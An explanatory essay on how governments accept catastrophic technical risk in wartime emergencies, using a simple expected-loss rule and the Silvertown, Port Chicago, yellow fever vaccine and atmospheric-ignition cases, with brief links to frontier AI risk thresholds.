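# How states accept catastrophic technical risk in war and emergency, from munitions works to advanced AI

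## What it means to accept a catastrophic risk in an emergency

Governments at war, or in fear of mass death, have often used dangerous technology on terms they would have refused in calmer times. The main cases include the munitions works of the First World War, the first reactors and nuclear weapons, and the Covid-19 vaccines. In each case, the people in charge had to weigh the danger of using a technology against the danger of going without it. Governments and companies now face a version of this choice over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One fear is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

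### Terms

A catastrophic technical risk is a chance that a technology, through error or malfunction, kills on a mass scale or does irreversible harm. The term excludes deliberate harm, so it covers the risk that a bomb explodes in storage but not the destruction of a city at which its crew aimed it. There is no agreed number of deaths that counts as "mass scale". *California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The law professor Eric Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) concerns much larger hazards, in which a small trigger releases enormous forces and nobody can repair the damage. A court can make the owner pay after an ordinary accident, but payment means nothing after millions of deaths, so any restraint has to come beforehand.

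An emergency is a situation in which decision-makers believe, rightly or wrongly, that defeat, mass death or national collapse is near. The Congressional Research Service's guide *National Emergency Powers* (2019) lists four aspects of an emergency: it is sudden, it threatens life, somebody has to perceive it, and it calls for immediate action. The guide also cites the constitutional scholar Edward Corwin, who considered emergencies too unstable and too rare for officials to handle "according to rule". Engineers write safety rules for recurring work, so those rules are likely to clash with the demands of an emergency from the start. Emergency sponsorship means that a government funds, directs or compels a project because it sees an emergency. The US Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president prioritise and regulate military manufacture, is a standing tool for it.

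A risk threshold is the level of risk above which a project must stop or add safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI companies have mostly relied on capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards once a model can do certain things, because risk estimates are still unreliable.

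A waiver is formal permission to skip a safety rule that otherwise applies. NASA, the American space agency, defines its waivers as documented authorisations. Its safety rules, *NPR 8715.3E*, require staff to meet every requirement unless the agency formally grants relief, and they describe requests for relief as an expected part of the system. A waiver documents the rule, the reason and who approved it, which leaves a much fuller record than quietly ignoring the rule.

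### A simple rule for the decision

Suppose a government considers a technology that might avert defeat and might also go disastrously wrong. On the simplest rule, it should accept the risk if

p × D < Δq × L

Here p is the chance that the technology causes a catastrophe, and D is the loss if it does. Δq (read "delta q") is how much the technology reduces the chance of defeat, and L is the loss from defeat. The left side is the expected loss from using the technology, and the right side is the expected loss that it prevents.

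Suppose, hypothetically, that a technology has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 100 million people, which makes 100,000 expected deaths. It also cuts the chance of a defeat that would kill 10 million people by five percentage points, which saves 500,000 lives in expectation. The expected lives saved far exceed the expected deaths, so the risk is worth taking by this measure. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 instead, the expected deaths rise to a million and the risk is no longer worth taking. The break-even point is 1 in 200, so a government deciding whether to go ahead has to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100 for an event that has never happened.

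Some people object to multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003), a physicist's critique of the safety case for a particle collider, describes one such dispute. Scientists had put the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth at no more than 2 in 100 million over ten years. Kent multiplied that by a world population of 6 billion to get at most 120 expected deaths. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called this step "absurd". Kent replied that risk analysts normally assume that people are risk averse and that society loses at least N times as much from N deaths as from one. If so, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everybody is at least as bad as the certainty of killing 120 people, and no government would have approved a collider that was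 certain to kill 120 people.

The argument also applies to war, but defeat is a mass loss too, and a cautious leader will also be averse to that. In the invented case, the accident would kill ten times as many people as the defeat, so risk aversion should make the leader warier of the technology. It would make the leader less wary if the defeat would kill ten times as many people as the accident.

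The worst difficulty is p. When scientists calculate that a catastrophe has a given probability, the figure holds only if the calculation is sound, and argument failure is the case in which the calculation showing that something is safe is itself wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

"Probing the Improbable" gives the example of a report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the overall chance of disaster is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. This allowance for error is modest, since the paper cites an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers would be retracted if every journal received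 the scrutiny of the best ones, and retraction catches only gross and visible mistakes.

Johnson recounts that before NASA's Cassini probe swung past the Earth in 1999 with 72 pounds of plutonium on board, the agency put the chance that a software error would throw it off course at 3 in a trillion. Weeks after Cassini passed safely, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to a software error in which some code used English units instead of metric ones.

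In the invented case, the scientists report a risk of 1 in 1,000, but they have worked fast. An outsider would give their argument a 10% chance of being flawed, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is. The formula then gives a combined risk of 0.59%, or about 1 in 170. Expected deaths are now 590,000 and the bet fails, although the scientists' calculation has not changed. Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument for safety shrinks the gap between the reported risk and the combined one, but making that argument takes time, which is scarce in an emergency.

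A bet that passes the test may still not be the best one available. Suppose a few months of further checks and safeguards would cut p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 but lower Δq by half a percentage point. Going ahead at once would save 400,000 lives on balance, while waiting would save 440,000.

### What an emergency changes

An emergency can affect a decision about whether to accept a catastrophic risk in three ways: the stakes change, people demand less evidence, and fewer people can say no. These changes often happen together, which makes them easy to confuse.

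Higher stakes increase the benefit, which is the right-hand side of the rule. A power station in peacetime supplies electricity that other stations could also supply, so the public has little reason to tolerate a chance of disaster from it. A country close to defeat has much more to gain, and may reasonably run a risk that it would have refused a year earlier. Kent points out that benefits can justify a risk but can never make it negligible, so an official who calls a risk negligible has to show that p × D is tiny, regardless of the benefit.

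Accepting weaker evidence about a risk is different from accepting the risk itself. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, contend that weaker evidence is being accepted for military AI. They say AI developers cite an arms race with China to justify replacing established safety engineering, in which a system must meet a stated threshold for a stated use, with general tests of what a model can do. They are open critics of the industry, and the developers they criticise take the race seriously. But they are right about what to look for, which is whether people still asked for the proof they would normally have required.

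Deciding with less proof can be sensible when delay would cause deaths. But the stakes already include the harm from delay, as a smaller Δq if the technology arrives late. An honest estimate of p should rise when a test is skipped, because its result remains unknown.

An emergency can shift authority by removing people who could have refused a risk. In ordinary procurement, greater risks need approval from more senior officials. Under US defence rules of the mid-2010s, a program manager could accept a low or medium risk, but a high risk went to the service's top acquisition official and also needed the agreement of a representative of the equipment's users. Emergency powers tend to concentrate decisions in the executive. In 1861 Abraham Lincoln blockaded the southern ports and enlarged the army and navy before Congress met, then told it he had taken the measures "whether strictly legal or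 not". In 1973 a Senate committee counted some 470 provisions of US law that gave the executive extraordinary authority in a national emergency. Three years later, Congress set procedures for using them.

Regulators may also have no say over a government's own projects. SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Johnson found that US courts could hardly review the risks of a federal agency's own experiments, even in peacetime.

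Consulting fewer people can speed up a project, but any value in that speed is again part of the stakes. Weaker evidence and fewer approvers do not make a reactor or a vaccine safer. Of the three changes, only the change in stakes can by itself justify running more risk. Scholars have proposed several reasons why leaders under threat take bad bets anyway, some psychological and some to do with the position of a leader who expects to lose office.

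### Where the rule falls short

The rule counts deaths, but extinction would also prevent all future lives. Kent roughly estimated that if about 10 billion people, each living 100 years, could go on inhabiting the Earth for its remaining billion years, destroying it now would mean the loss of some 10^17 lives, ten million times the number alive. Using that figure for D in the invented case lowers the break-even p from 1 in 200 to 1 in 200 billion. Kent conceded that counting future lives is controversial, since it is hard to say who suffers the loss of people who never exist. Someone who rejects this step still has to explain why killing everybody is no worse than killing almost everybody. A defender of the bet can also count lasting losses from defeat, such as generations of tyranny, though few defeats threaten anything on the scale of 10^17 lives. The wartime question of whether an atomic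 bomb could ignite the atmosphere concerned a risk of extinction.

The people at risk may never have agreed to it. Koessler and colleagues note that consent is a separate criterion in risk management, alongside numerical thresholds and the duty to make a risk as low as is reasonably practicable. The rule has no term for consent, and it doesn't specify whose deaths count in D. In the invented case, suppose that only 5 million of the 100 million victims would be the government's own citizens. A government that counts only their deaths will accept the technology at any p below 1 in 10, which is twenty times the break-even level for the world. Enemies, neutrals and people not yet born have no say in the decision, and they may bear most of the risk.

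The government may also be wrong that there is an emergency. US law gives little protection against this, because the National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define an emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Definition of National Emergency under the National Emergencies Act*, a court might take the lack of a definition as a sign that Congress meant to leave it to the president. In the invented case, the bet is worth taking only if Δq is at least one percentage point. If the enemy is weaker than the government fears, or has no rival weapon, the true Δq may be close to zero. Errors in Δq are also harder to detect than errors in p, because an explosion may eventually reveal that p was underestimated, but nobody can observe whether the country would have been defeated without the technology.

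Those who fear a rival also argue that the rival will run the risk anyway. AI companies increasingly reason in terms of marginal risk, which is the risk a developer adds to what rivals already cause, rather than the total risk of its own system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that they measure marginal risk from inconsistent baselines. The choice of baseline changes the result. If two countries each run an independent 1-in-100 risk, the total is 1.99 in 100, so the second country has added almost its full 1 in 100. Its marginal risk is small only if its project stops or replaces the rival's.

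### Reading the cases

Thin evidence and unchecked authority also occur outside emergencies. In April 1964 the United States aborted the launch of a navigation satellite, and a generator holding 2.2 pounds of plutonium burned up in the upper atmosphere. The designers had intended it to burn up in such an accident because they preferred spreading the plutonium over the whole globe to dropping it on one population. The plutonium was later found in soil samples from both hemispheres. Johnson scales down NASA's projection for a Cassini accident and estimates about 152 deaths, a crude figure that nobody can check because so few deaths couldn't be detected against the background rate of cancer.

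The collider that Kent criticised was at Brookhaven, a US government laboratory, and was used for pure science. Its safety panel said that one upper bound on the chance of destroying the Earth, 1 in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". The panel withdrew the remark after Kent objected, but maintained that theory alone ruled out the danger. As far as Kent knew, the laboratory never sought new authorisation based on the revised report.

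The fact that an accident happened during a war is weak evidence that the war caused it. It is useful to compare what the institution did with what it or a similar one did in quieter years, and to ask whether it normally ran the test it skipped and whether somebody normally had the power to stop the work.

The record is also uneven. An explosion leads to inquiries, lawsuits and histories, while a risk that came to nothing may survive only as a line in a file, and one that an official refused may leave no trace. Nobody can therefore divide the known disasters by the number of gambles to get a rate. A gamble that ended in human extinction would be missing too, because nobody would have survived to record it. Good outcomes also mislead, since a leader who takes the invented bet at 1 in 100, where it fails the rule, will avoid catastrophe 99 times out of 100 and will probably look wise.

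## Munitions and vaccines in the two world wars, 1915–1944

Three accidents from the world wars are documented well enough to show who set a precaution aside and why. A TNT works blew up in east London in 1917, American soldiers caught hepatitis from a vaccine in 1942, and a ship full of ammunition exploded at a California pier in 1944. These hazards were much smaller than those of the atomic bomb project, but each accident exceeded California's modern threshold of 50 people dead or seriously injured.

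### Silvertown, 1917

Britain's Explosives Act of 1875 imposed planning and safety rules on explosives factories. TNT is fairly stable compared with gunpowder and detonates only under great heat or pressure, and in 1910 the government exempted it from the Act, according to a centenary article in The Conversation that draws on the official inquiry. The most important peacetime rule therefore no longer covered TNT when the war began. Silvertown was also outside the area covered by the Victorian building act that controlled dangerous trades in the capital, according to London Museum's *Silvertown 1917*.

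By the spring of 1915 the British army in France was short of high-explosive shells, and the scandal helped bring down the government. The new coalition created a Ministry of Munitions in June. Britain was sending France all it could spare of an older explosive, lyddite, and filling its own shells with amatol, a mixture of TNT and ammonium nitrate. The TNT came from different works at different purities and had to be brought up to one standard. In a 1939 account that appears in Greenwich Industrial History's *Silvertown Explosion* (2019), H. A. Humphrey, who worked on explosives supply, recalled that the best pre-war purification process needed more care than unskilled wartime workers could give it. Chemists at Brunner Mond, a soda manufacturer, worked out a better process.

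Lord Moulton, a lawyer, ran the government's explosives supply. At a conference on 5 June 1915, the firm agreed to convert its Silvertown plant, and purification began there in September. The plant stood 200 yards from dense rows of workers' houses, among businesses that held oil, creosote, flour and wood, according to The History of London's *The Silvertown Explosion*. About 3,000 people lived nearby.

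Accounts differ on how willing the firm was. Humphrey wrote only that it agreed despite losing trade. Brunner Mond claimed in 1923 that it had strongly objected to such dangerous work in a crowded district and had given in because of the urgency. The firm had an interest in saying so after the disaster, but Moulton's own explanation gives the claim some support. He knew of the danger to civilians, and he later said that "we could see no other way of obtaining purifying works" in time. The Newham Recorder quotes Francis Freeth, the firm's chief chemist, as recalling that he and his colleagues used to write to Silvertown to warn that the plant would explode sooner or later, and were told that "it was worth the risk". Those letters went to the firm's own works, so its managers may have accepted the risk as readily as the ministry did.

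British manufacturers understood TNT poorly in 1914 and thought its main danger was fire, as Wayne Cocroft writes in a chapter of MacLeod and Johnson's *Frontline and Factory* (2007). In 1915 a TNT plant at Ardeer in Scotland exploded and killed one person. The committee that investigated recommended ending TNT's exemption from the Explosives Act, but the government ignored the advice. The Silvertown inquiry later listed 29 previous fires or accidental detonations. The ministry's file on precautions at the Silvertown works, held by The National Archives as *Precautions against explosions, fires, etc., at Brunner Mond T.N.T. works, Silvertown*, dates from 17 November 1916. Three weeks before the Silvertown explosion, a government inspection found TNT on the floor and metal tools, which can strike sparks, inside the TNT building.

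On the evening of 19 January 1917 the building caught fire, and within minutes 53 tons of TNT exploded. The committee of inquiry released only its conclusions, which the Manawatu Herald printed in New Zealand as *East London Explosion* (1917). The fire began in the pot where workers melted the crude TNT, or in the structure just above it. The committee could not determine whether a spark from friction or impact, or the spontaneous ignition of decomposing material, had started it. Nor could it exclude sabotage, although the police found no evidence of any. Humphrey's later claim that the cause had been proved to be a self-igniting dust under the roof goes well beyond the committee's conclusions.

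The committee counted 69 people killed on the spot, 98 seriously injured and 328 slightly injured. Four of the seriously injured died in hospital, bringing the total deaths to 73. Ten of the 20 people on the shift died, so the other 63 dead were residents, firemen and others nearby.

The inquiry also blamed the firm for purifying and storing TNT in the same building. With separate storage, the committee thought, "a disaster of this magnitude might have been avoided". The plant purified about 70 tons a week, so the TNT that exploded was about five days' output. The shell shortage partly explains the choice of site, but it explains the stockpile and the metal tools much less well, since moving TNT away and banning steel from the room would have reduced output only slightly.

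Ministers kept the full report secret until 1957. Sir Laming Worthington Evans, a junior munitions minister, told the Commons that publishing it would give information to the enemy, according to Hansard (1917), the record of parliamentary debates. Hansard also records that when he was asked a week later which official had been responsible for precautions, he named nobody. He replied that the emergency had compelled the government to use every possible facility, and that the minister accepted full responsibility. The ministry paid reasonable claims "without admitting liability".

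Some of the remedies came quickly. According to Hansard, Christopher Addison, the Minister of Munitions, said in March 1917 that he had ordered works in populated areas to hold the lowest possible working stock. Later that month the Wanganui Herald's *The East London Explosion* (1917) carried an official statement that the committee's recommendations on handling TNT were now in force. But the government did not bring TNT under the Explosives Act until August, after another works in a built-up area, at Ashton-under-Lyne near Manchester, had exploded and killed more than 40 people.

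Moulton's defence that there was no other way may have been weaker when Silvertown exploded in January 1917 than when he chose it, because a safer plant may already have been running. Brunner Mond began building that plant in November 1915 at Gadbrook in Cheshire, in steel and concrete, spread along a quarter of a mile. Humphrey's account, as reprinted, dates its first output to February 1918, but this may be a misprint for 1916, because other accounts have Gadbrook running before the explosion. There was still a case for Silvertown, since Addison was still telling Parliament that the big new factories away from towns could not meet demand.

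Deaths in the explosives industry rose from 1 per 1,000 employees before the war to 1.25 during it, according to Historic England's *First World War* page on accidental explosions. That is a modest increase for an industry with many new workers and new explosives. Purpose-built factories also exploded, killing 108 people at Faversham in 1916 and 134 at Chilwell in 1918. Building in a town mostly affected whether people outside the works would also die in an explosion.

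### Port Chicago, 1944

The Navy historian Haley (2024), in *Second-Class Citizens Fighting in a First-Class War*, describes Port Chicago as a naval depot 36 miles from San Francisco where trains delivered munitions for the Pacific war. The Navy's instructions did not sufficiently cover handling ordnance in port during wartime. The Coast Guard had compiled a more specific standard in 1943, in the middle of the war, so the Navy could hardly object that it was meant for peacetime. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Port Chicago Naval Magazine Explosion*, the depot followed the standard selectively because of the pace of work.

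According to a copy of the same summary on DVIDS, the US military's media service, the depot was close to the limit of its capacity by 1944. Captain Nelson Goss, who commanded the Mare Island Navy Yard and had authority over Port Chicago, had set a target of ten short tons per hatch per hour, which most of the loading officers thought was too high. Captain Merrill Kinne, who took over the depot in April 1944 with no training in loading munitions, tallied each crew's average on a chalkboard, and loading became a speed contest.

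The Navy was segregated, and all the men who loaded munitions at the Port Chicago depot in California were African American. The Navy trained them unevenly at best, and their officers had not learned to handle munitions until they were posted to Mare Island. Morale among officers and men was extremely low in the depot's early days. The US Navy's *War Time History of U.S. Naval Magazine, Port Chicago, California* (1945) lists a shortage of experienced officers among the reasons.

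It is hard to find a moment when somebody decided to accept the risk of an explosion. The Navy's summary describes a command that overrode basic safety procedures as demands kept growing, which is much less formal than granting a waiver. At Port Chicago, warnings were available in the Coast Guard's standard and from the officers on the pier, but the target did not change.

The explosion came at 10.19 p.m. on 17 July 1944. The court of inquiry's *Finding of Facts, Opinion and Recommendations* (Navy Department Library) records 429 tons of munitions on the pier and another 4,606 tons on the ship moored to it, the E. A. Bryan. Together they contained about 1,900 tons of high explosive, some 36 times the weight of the TNT that exploded at Silvertown. The blast killed 320 people, most of them black sailors, though a Navy count of late 1945 gave 319. Only 51 bodies were intact enough to identify,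 according to the Naval History and Heritage Command.

Admiral Carleton Wright, who commanded the naval district, convened the court of inquiry four days after the explosion under a captain from Mare Island. The court therefore had little independence from the officers whose work it was judging. Nobody on the pier survived, and the cause remains unknown. The National Park Service's *Port Chicago Naval Magazine National Memorial*, a visitor brochure, attributes the explosion to unsafe loading practices, which is plausible but unproven. The evidence that loading practices were unsafe is much stronger, because it comes from the Navy's own findings. The court's opinion, which the Navy Department Library reproduces, still described the property losses as "incident to the prosecution of the war".

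In August the Navy ordered survivors back to loading ammunition, this time at Mare Island, and 258 of them refused. The Navy tried 50 of them for mutiny, and the court-martial convicted all 50 and sentenced each to 15 years. Admiral Wright later reviewed the verdicts and reduced 40 of the sentences. The Navy convicted the other 208 men of disobeying orders.

The trials were unfair. Dupuy writes in *Navy Exonerates 256 Black Sailors Punished after 1944 Port Chicago Explosion* that the Navy tried the men together despite their conflicting interests and denied them a meaningful right to counsel. It also held the trials before the court of inquiry had finished its report, so the defence could not use the court's recommendations for safer loading. President Clinton pardoned one of the convicted, Freddie Meeks, in 1999. On 17 July 2024, 80 years after the explosion, the Navy exonerated the 256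 men whose convictions still stood.

The Navy reformed its loading rules much faster. According to the Navy Department Library, the court recommended that inspectors examine every merchant ship on arrival and again, thoroughly, after fuelling, with special attention to its cargo gear. The Contra Costa County Bar Association's *History of the Port Chicago Disaster* also includes a suggestion that munitions loading never be made a competition. The Navy put most of the recommendations into effect before the war ended, including at the rebuilt depot.

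### The yellow fever vaccine, 1942

It is harder to say which rule gave way in the case of the yellow fever vaccine. Scientists developed the 17D strain in 1937, and the Rockefeller Foundation's laboratory made the vaccine with human blood serum. *Medical Virology of Hepatitis B* explains that adding serum to vaccines was not unusual then, and that the makers thought it necessary to keep this one stable. Nobody had to lift a prohibition to use serum, but the ordinary practice of finding out what had happened to earlier patients before giving a product to millions was not followed.

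The army feared losing troops to yellow fever in the tropics. On 30 January 1941, ten months before the United States entered the war, it ordered vaccination for all military personnel stationed in the tropical parts of the Western Hemisphere, and the programme later grew enormously. *The Absence of Yellow Fever in Asia* reports that the foundation supplied nearly 7 million doses to American and British troops. It also notes that the Japanese army did not have infectious yellow fever virus, so any fear that it would use the disease as a weapon was mistaken.

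Doctors had seen this kind of harm by 1885, when a physician named Lürmann described an epidemic of jaundice, a sign of liver disease, after a smallpox vaccination campaign that used material from human bodies. *Mortality and Morbidity Among Military Personnel and Civilians During the 1930s* (2013), a systematic review, concludes that the authorities could have avoided the army's cases by searching the literature thoroughly.

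That judgement relies partly on hindsight, since a reader in 1941 would have had to connect scattered reports about different vaccines. But *Jaundice in Army Personnel in the Western Region of the United States* (Sawyer, Meyer and colleagues, 1944) has sections on earlier outbreaks of jaundice after vaccination in England and Brazil. The army's vaccine had itself sporadically caused jaundice before, according to a National Library of Medicine note on the papers of Wilbur Sawyer, who ran the Rockefeller division that made it. So the vaccine's makers had at least seen signs of the danger, even if the army missed it.

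There was no test for the virus in the serum, and a donor who had never had jaundice and seemed healthy could still pass it on. Jaundice appeared only 14 to 15 weeks after the injection, according to *Aspects on the history of transmission and favor of distribution of viruses*. A trial that monitored people for a month would have found nothing wrong, and by the time the first soldiers fell ill, the army had been giving the vaccine for another three months. In 2020, regulators of the Covid-19 vaccines again had to decide how long to monitor vaccinated people.

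Large outbreaks of jaundice reached the army in March 1942, and about 50,000 soldiers were hospitalized. Four decades later, Seeff and colleagues (1987), in *A serologic follow-up of the 1942 epidemic of post-vaccination hepatitis*, identified the cause as hepatitis B, a virus that attacks the liver. In 1985 they interviewed 597 veterans and tested their blood. They found antibodies to the virus in 97% of the men who had received the suspect vaccine and developed jaundice, 76% of those who had received it and stayed well, and 13% of a comparison group who had received a vaccine without serum.

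The gap between 76% and 13% shows that most of the men who never felt ill had also caught the virus, and that ordinary exposure after 1942 explains only a small part of the infections. Extrapolating from the sample gives about 280,000 unrecognised infections on top of the 50,000 cases, or 330,000 in all, so only about 15% of the infected soldiers became visibly ill. Just one of the tested men still carried the virus, which is reassuring, but the study could not include anyone who had died before 1985. *The Absence of Yellow Fever in Asia* gives a lower count of nearly 27,000 cases, probably from an earlier tally.

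Sawyer went to investigate his own division's product with his colleague Johannes Bauer as soon as reports arrived. The army changed to a vaccine without serum in May 1942, about two months after the large outbreaks began. *Memo to McCloy about Yellow Fever* (1943), written for a senior War Department official, stated that no jaundice had followed vaccination since the change. It still attributed the earlier cases to an "unknown" factor in the serum, so the army had fixed the fault long before anyone identified the virus.

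### Accepted, ignored and missed

Silvertown is the clearest example of a risk that officials knew about and accepted. Moulton chose the site for speed, knowing that civilians lived beside it. But he had accepted only the risk of the location, and the government also ignored the Ardeer committee's advice to regulate TNT. At Port Chicago, the command ignored a known risk, since the depot departed from an existing detailed standard whenever loading fell behind. The army missed the hepatitis risk because nobody properly searched the record before vaccinating on a vast scale.

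The war's role in the vaccine failure is less certain. The makers had been using human serum for years, so haste in 1941 did not introduce it. But the war made the consequences far larger, because millions of people received one producer's vaccine in a short time. A thorough literature search would probably have taken weeks, and the army had about ten months between its first order and Pearl Harbor.

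Under the simple rule, each shortcut is judged by how much it reduced the chance of defeat compared with the next best option. The serum made almost no difference, since the army was doing without it within two months. Faster loading got ammunition to the Pacific sooner, but the Navy was able to adopt most of the safer practices during the same war. The case is strongest for the Silvertown site, but by 1917 the gain there was limited, because a single state factory at Queensferry in Wales could make 500 tons of TNT a week and Silvertown purified 70. Those 70 tons mattered much more in the summer of 1915, when purification was holding up the supply.

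The quick repairs may make the alternatives look slightly easier than they were beforehand, because an accident frees money and attention that a cautious official could not have obtained the week before. Publishing what went wrong also helps. Sawyer and colleagues published a long investigation of the jaundice outbreak during the war. The Silvertown report may have contained details useful to Germany, but keeping all of it secret meant that people living beside other TNT works could not read that the committee thought a crowded district totally unsuitable for one.

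## Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, 1942–1979

The explosions at Silvertown and Port Chicago killed people near a plant or a pier, and the yellow fever vaccine harmed people who received it. In the summer of 1942, a handful of physicists in the United States considered an accident that would have killed everyone. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb might start a nuclear reaction in the air that could spread around the Earth. Writers often cite the episode as a wartime gamble with the whole planet. Whether it was one depends mostly on how much the physicists had worked out before the first test in July 1945, which some popular accounts overstate and others understate.

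### From Berkeley to the Trinity test

The worry arose from early work on the hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb relies on fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Fusion needs enormous heat, and in 1941 Enrico Fermi suggested that a fission explosion could supply it. In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, met a small group of theorists at Berkeley. They included Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023).

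Bethe told the story in a 1991 interview, which Horgan printed in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller pointed out that two nitrogen nuclei in the air could collide and turn into oxygen and carbon, releasing a lot of energy. Oppenheimer called this a terrible possibility and took it to his superior, Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the project's Chicago laboratory.

Compton was on holiday in 1942 when Oppenheimer came by train from Berkeley to see him, and he drove Oppenheimer to a house on a lake in Michigan (Wiescher and Langanke, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, 2024). Compton recalled in his memoir, *Atomic Quest*, that they decided more experiments were needed to confirm that the air would not ignite. *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, has Oppenheimer setting out from Los Alamos in July 1943, a year too late.

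While Oppenheimer was away, Bethe estimated how often two nitrogen nuclei would get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". He thought this quickly convinced Teller, and Oppenheimer too once he was back. In a 1982 interview, which Nautilus quotes, Bethe said he had never believed in the danger and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. He gave these accounts 40 and 49 years afterwards, when events had proved him right, so they may understate how long the doubt lasted.

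At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Konopinski, who worked through it in much more detail. Bethe thought Teller deserved credit for arranging this check after raising the alarm himself.

By the time of the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, the subject had become a joke. Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, and in one version on whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Bethe said that Fermi did not believe in the danger and wanted to relieve the tension. Bethe himself feared that the bomb would fizzle, because he had helped design the initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction.

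James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's leaders, had expected a quick flash, but the light filled the sky and seemed to last for seconds, according to his account, which the historian Alex Wellerstein quotes on Nuclear Secrecy Blog. His first thought was that the atmosphere had ignited, as people around him had joked it might a few minutes earlier. His reaction is weak evidence of how likely he had thought this beforehand, but it shows that the idea was still in people's minds three years after Bethe's estimate.

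### The physics in LA-602

The fullest surviving calculation is Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They reasoned that a reaction can spread through the air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. The safety factor is the ratio of energy loss to energy production, and when it is above 1, the reaction dies out. Where the three men lacked data, they chose the assumption that made ignition look more likely.

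They began with the energy produced. They looked mainly at collisions between two nitrogen nuclei, because nitrogen makes up most of the air and its nuclei are less stable than those of oxygen. Both nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they have to collide very fast to touch. This repulsion creates a barrier of about 8.5 million electronvolts (MeV), a unit of energy that physicists also use for temperature, with 1 MeV corresponding to about 11.6 billion degrees. Slower nuclei can occasionally get through the barrier by quantum tunnelling, but the probability falls steeply as their energy drops.

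The authors assumed that any two nuclei that overcame this barrier and touched would react, and that each reaction would release 17.7 MeV. That is the yield of the most energetic likely outcome, in which two nitrogen nuclei become a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus (an alpha particle).

They then considered how the heated air would lose energy. The products of a reaction share their energy quickly with other nuclei and more slowly with the much lighter electrons. The electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past the nuclei, a process called bremsstrahlung. Ordinary air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes and can't heat the next layer of air. The electrons lose so much energy this way that they stay colder than the nuclei.

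The last step was to compare the two rates at each temperature. At about 11 billion degrees, the reactions would have replaced only a thousandth of the energy the air was losing, giving a safety factor of about 1,000 (Yiu, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, 2020). The safety factor falls rapidly as the air gets hotter, which the authors called the one disquieting feature of their results. The abstract, reproduced in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, gives a value of only about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, or well over 100 billion degrees.

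No bomb could heat the air to the temperature at which the factor is only 1.6, which is uncomfortably small for a calculation with so many unknowns. Bethe (1946), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the temperature of the air or water around a bomb at roughly a million degrees, about 100,000 times lower, because a bomb's heavy casing and other inert parts absorb much of its heat.

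The bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air. An alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 metres through air before it stops, so most of the energy would leak out of a smaller hot region. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimated that heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take well over 1,000 tonnes of bomb material if all of it fissioned and all the energy went into the air, and that in practice at most 1% would. The Trinity explosion, at about 20 kilotons, released as much energy as the complete fission of about one kilogram.

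A larger hot region would keep the alpha particles in, but it would lose more energy through Compton scattering, in which X-rays crossing the region collide with hot electrons and carry off some of their energy. This loss would grow with the amount of air heated, and the authors concluded that it would stop any reaction before it had gone far compared with the depth of the atmosphere. They also considered steam from the oceans, which would add hydrogen to the air, and found that it made little difference.

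The authors called a chain reaction in air "impossible" in the abstract but were more cautious on the last page, where they wrote that some less simple mode of burning might still sustain itself. They added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might be catastrophic worldwide because of its shock and radioactive contamination. They considered further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. They were thinking partly of the hydrogen bomb, which they expected to be more dangerous in this respect than a fission bomb because less of its energy would turn into radiation inside the device.

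In the early 1950s Oak Ridge, another nuclear laboratory, built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke report that Alexander Zucker and the other physicists who made the measurements were not told by their superiors what they were for. The physicists found that nitrogen fuses less readily than assumed in LA-602, so the true safety factor was larger than 1.6 even at the worst temperature.

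### Before or after the test

LA-602 is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, so nobody could have consulted it in July 1945. Some popular accounts, including HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019), place it six months before the test, which makes the story a neater sequence of worry, formal report and decision.

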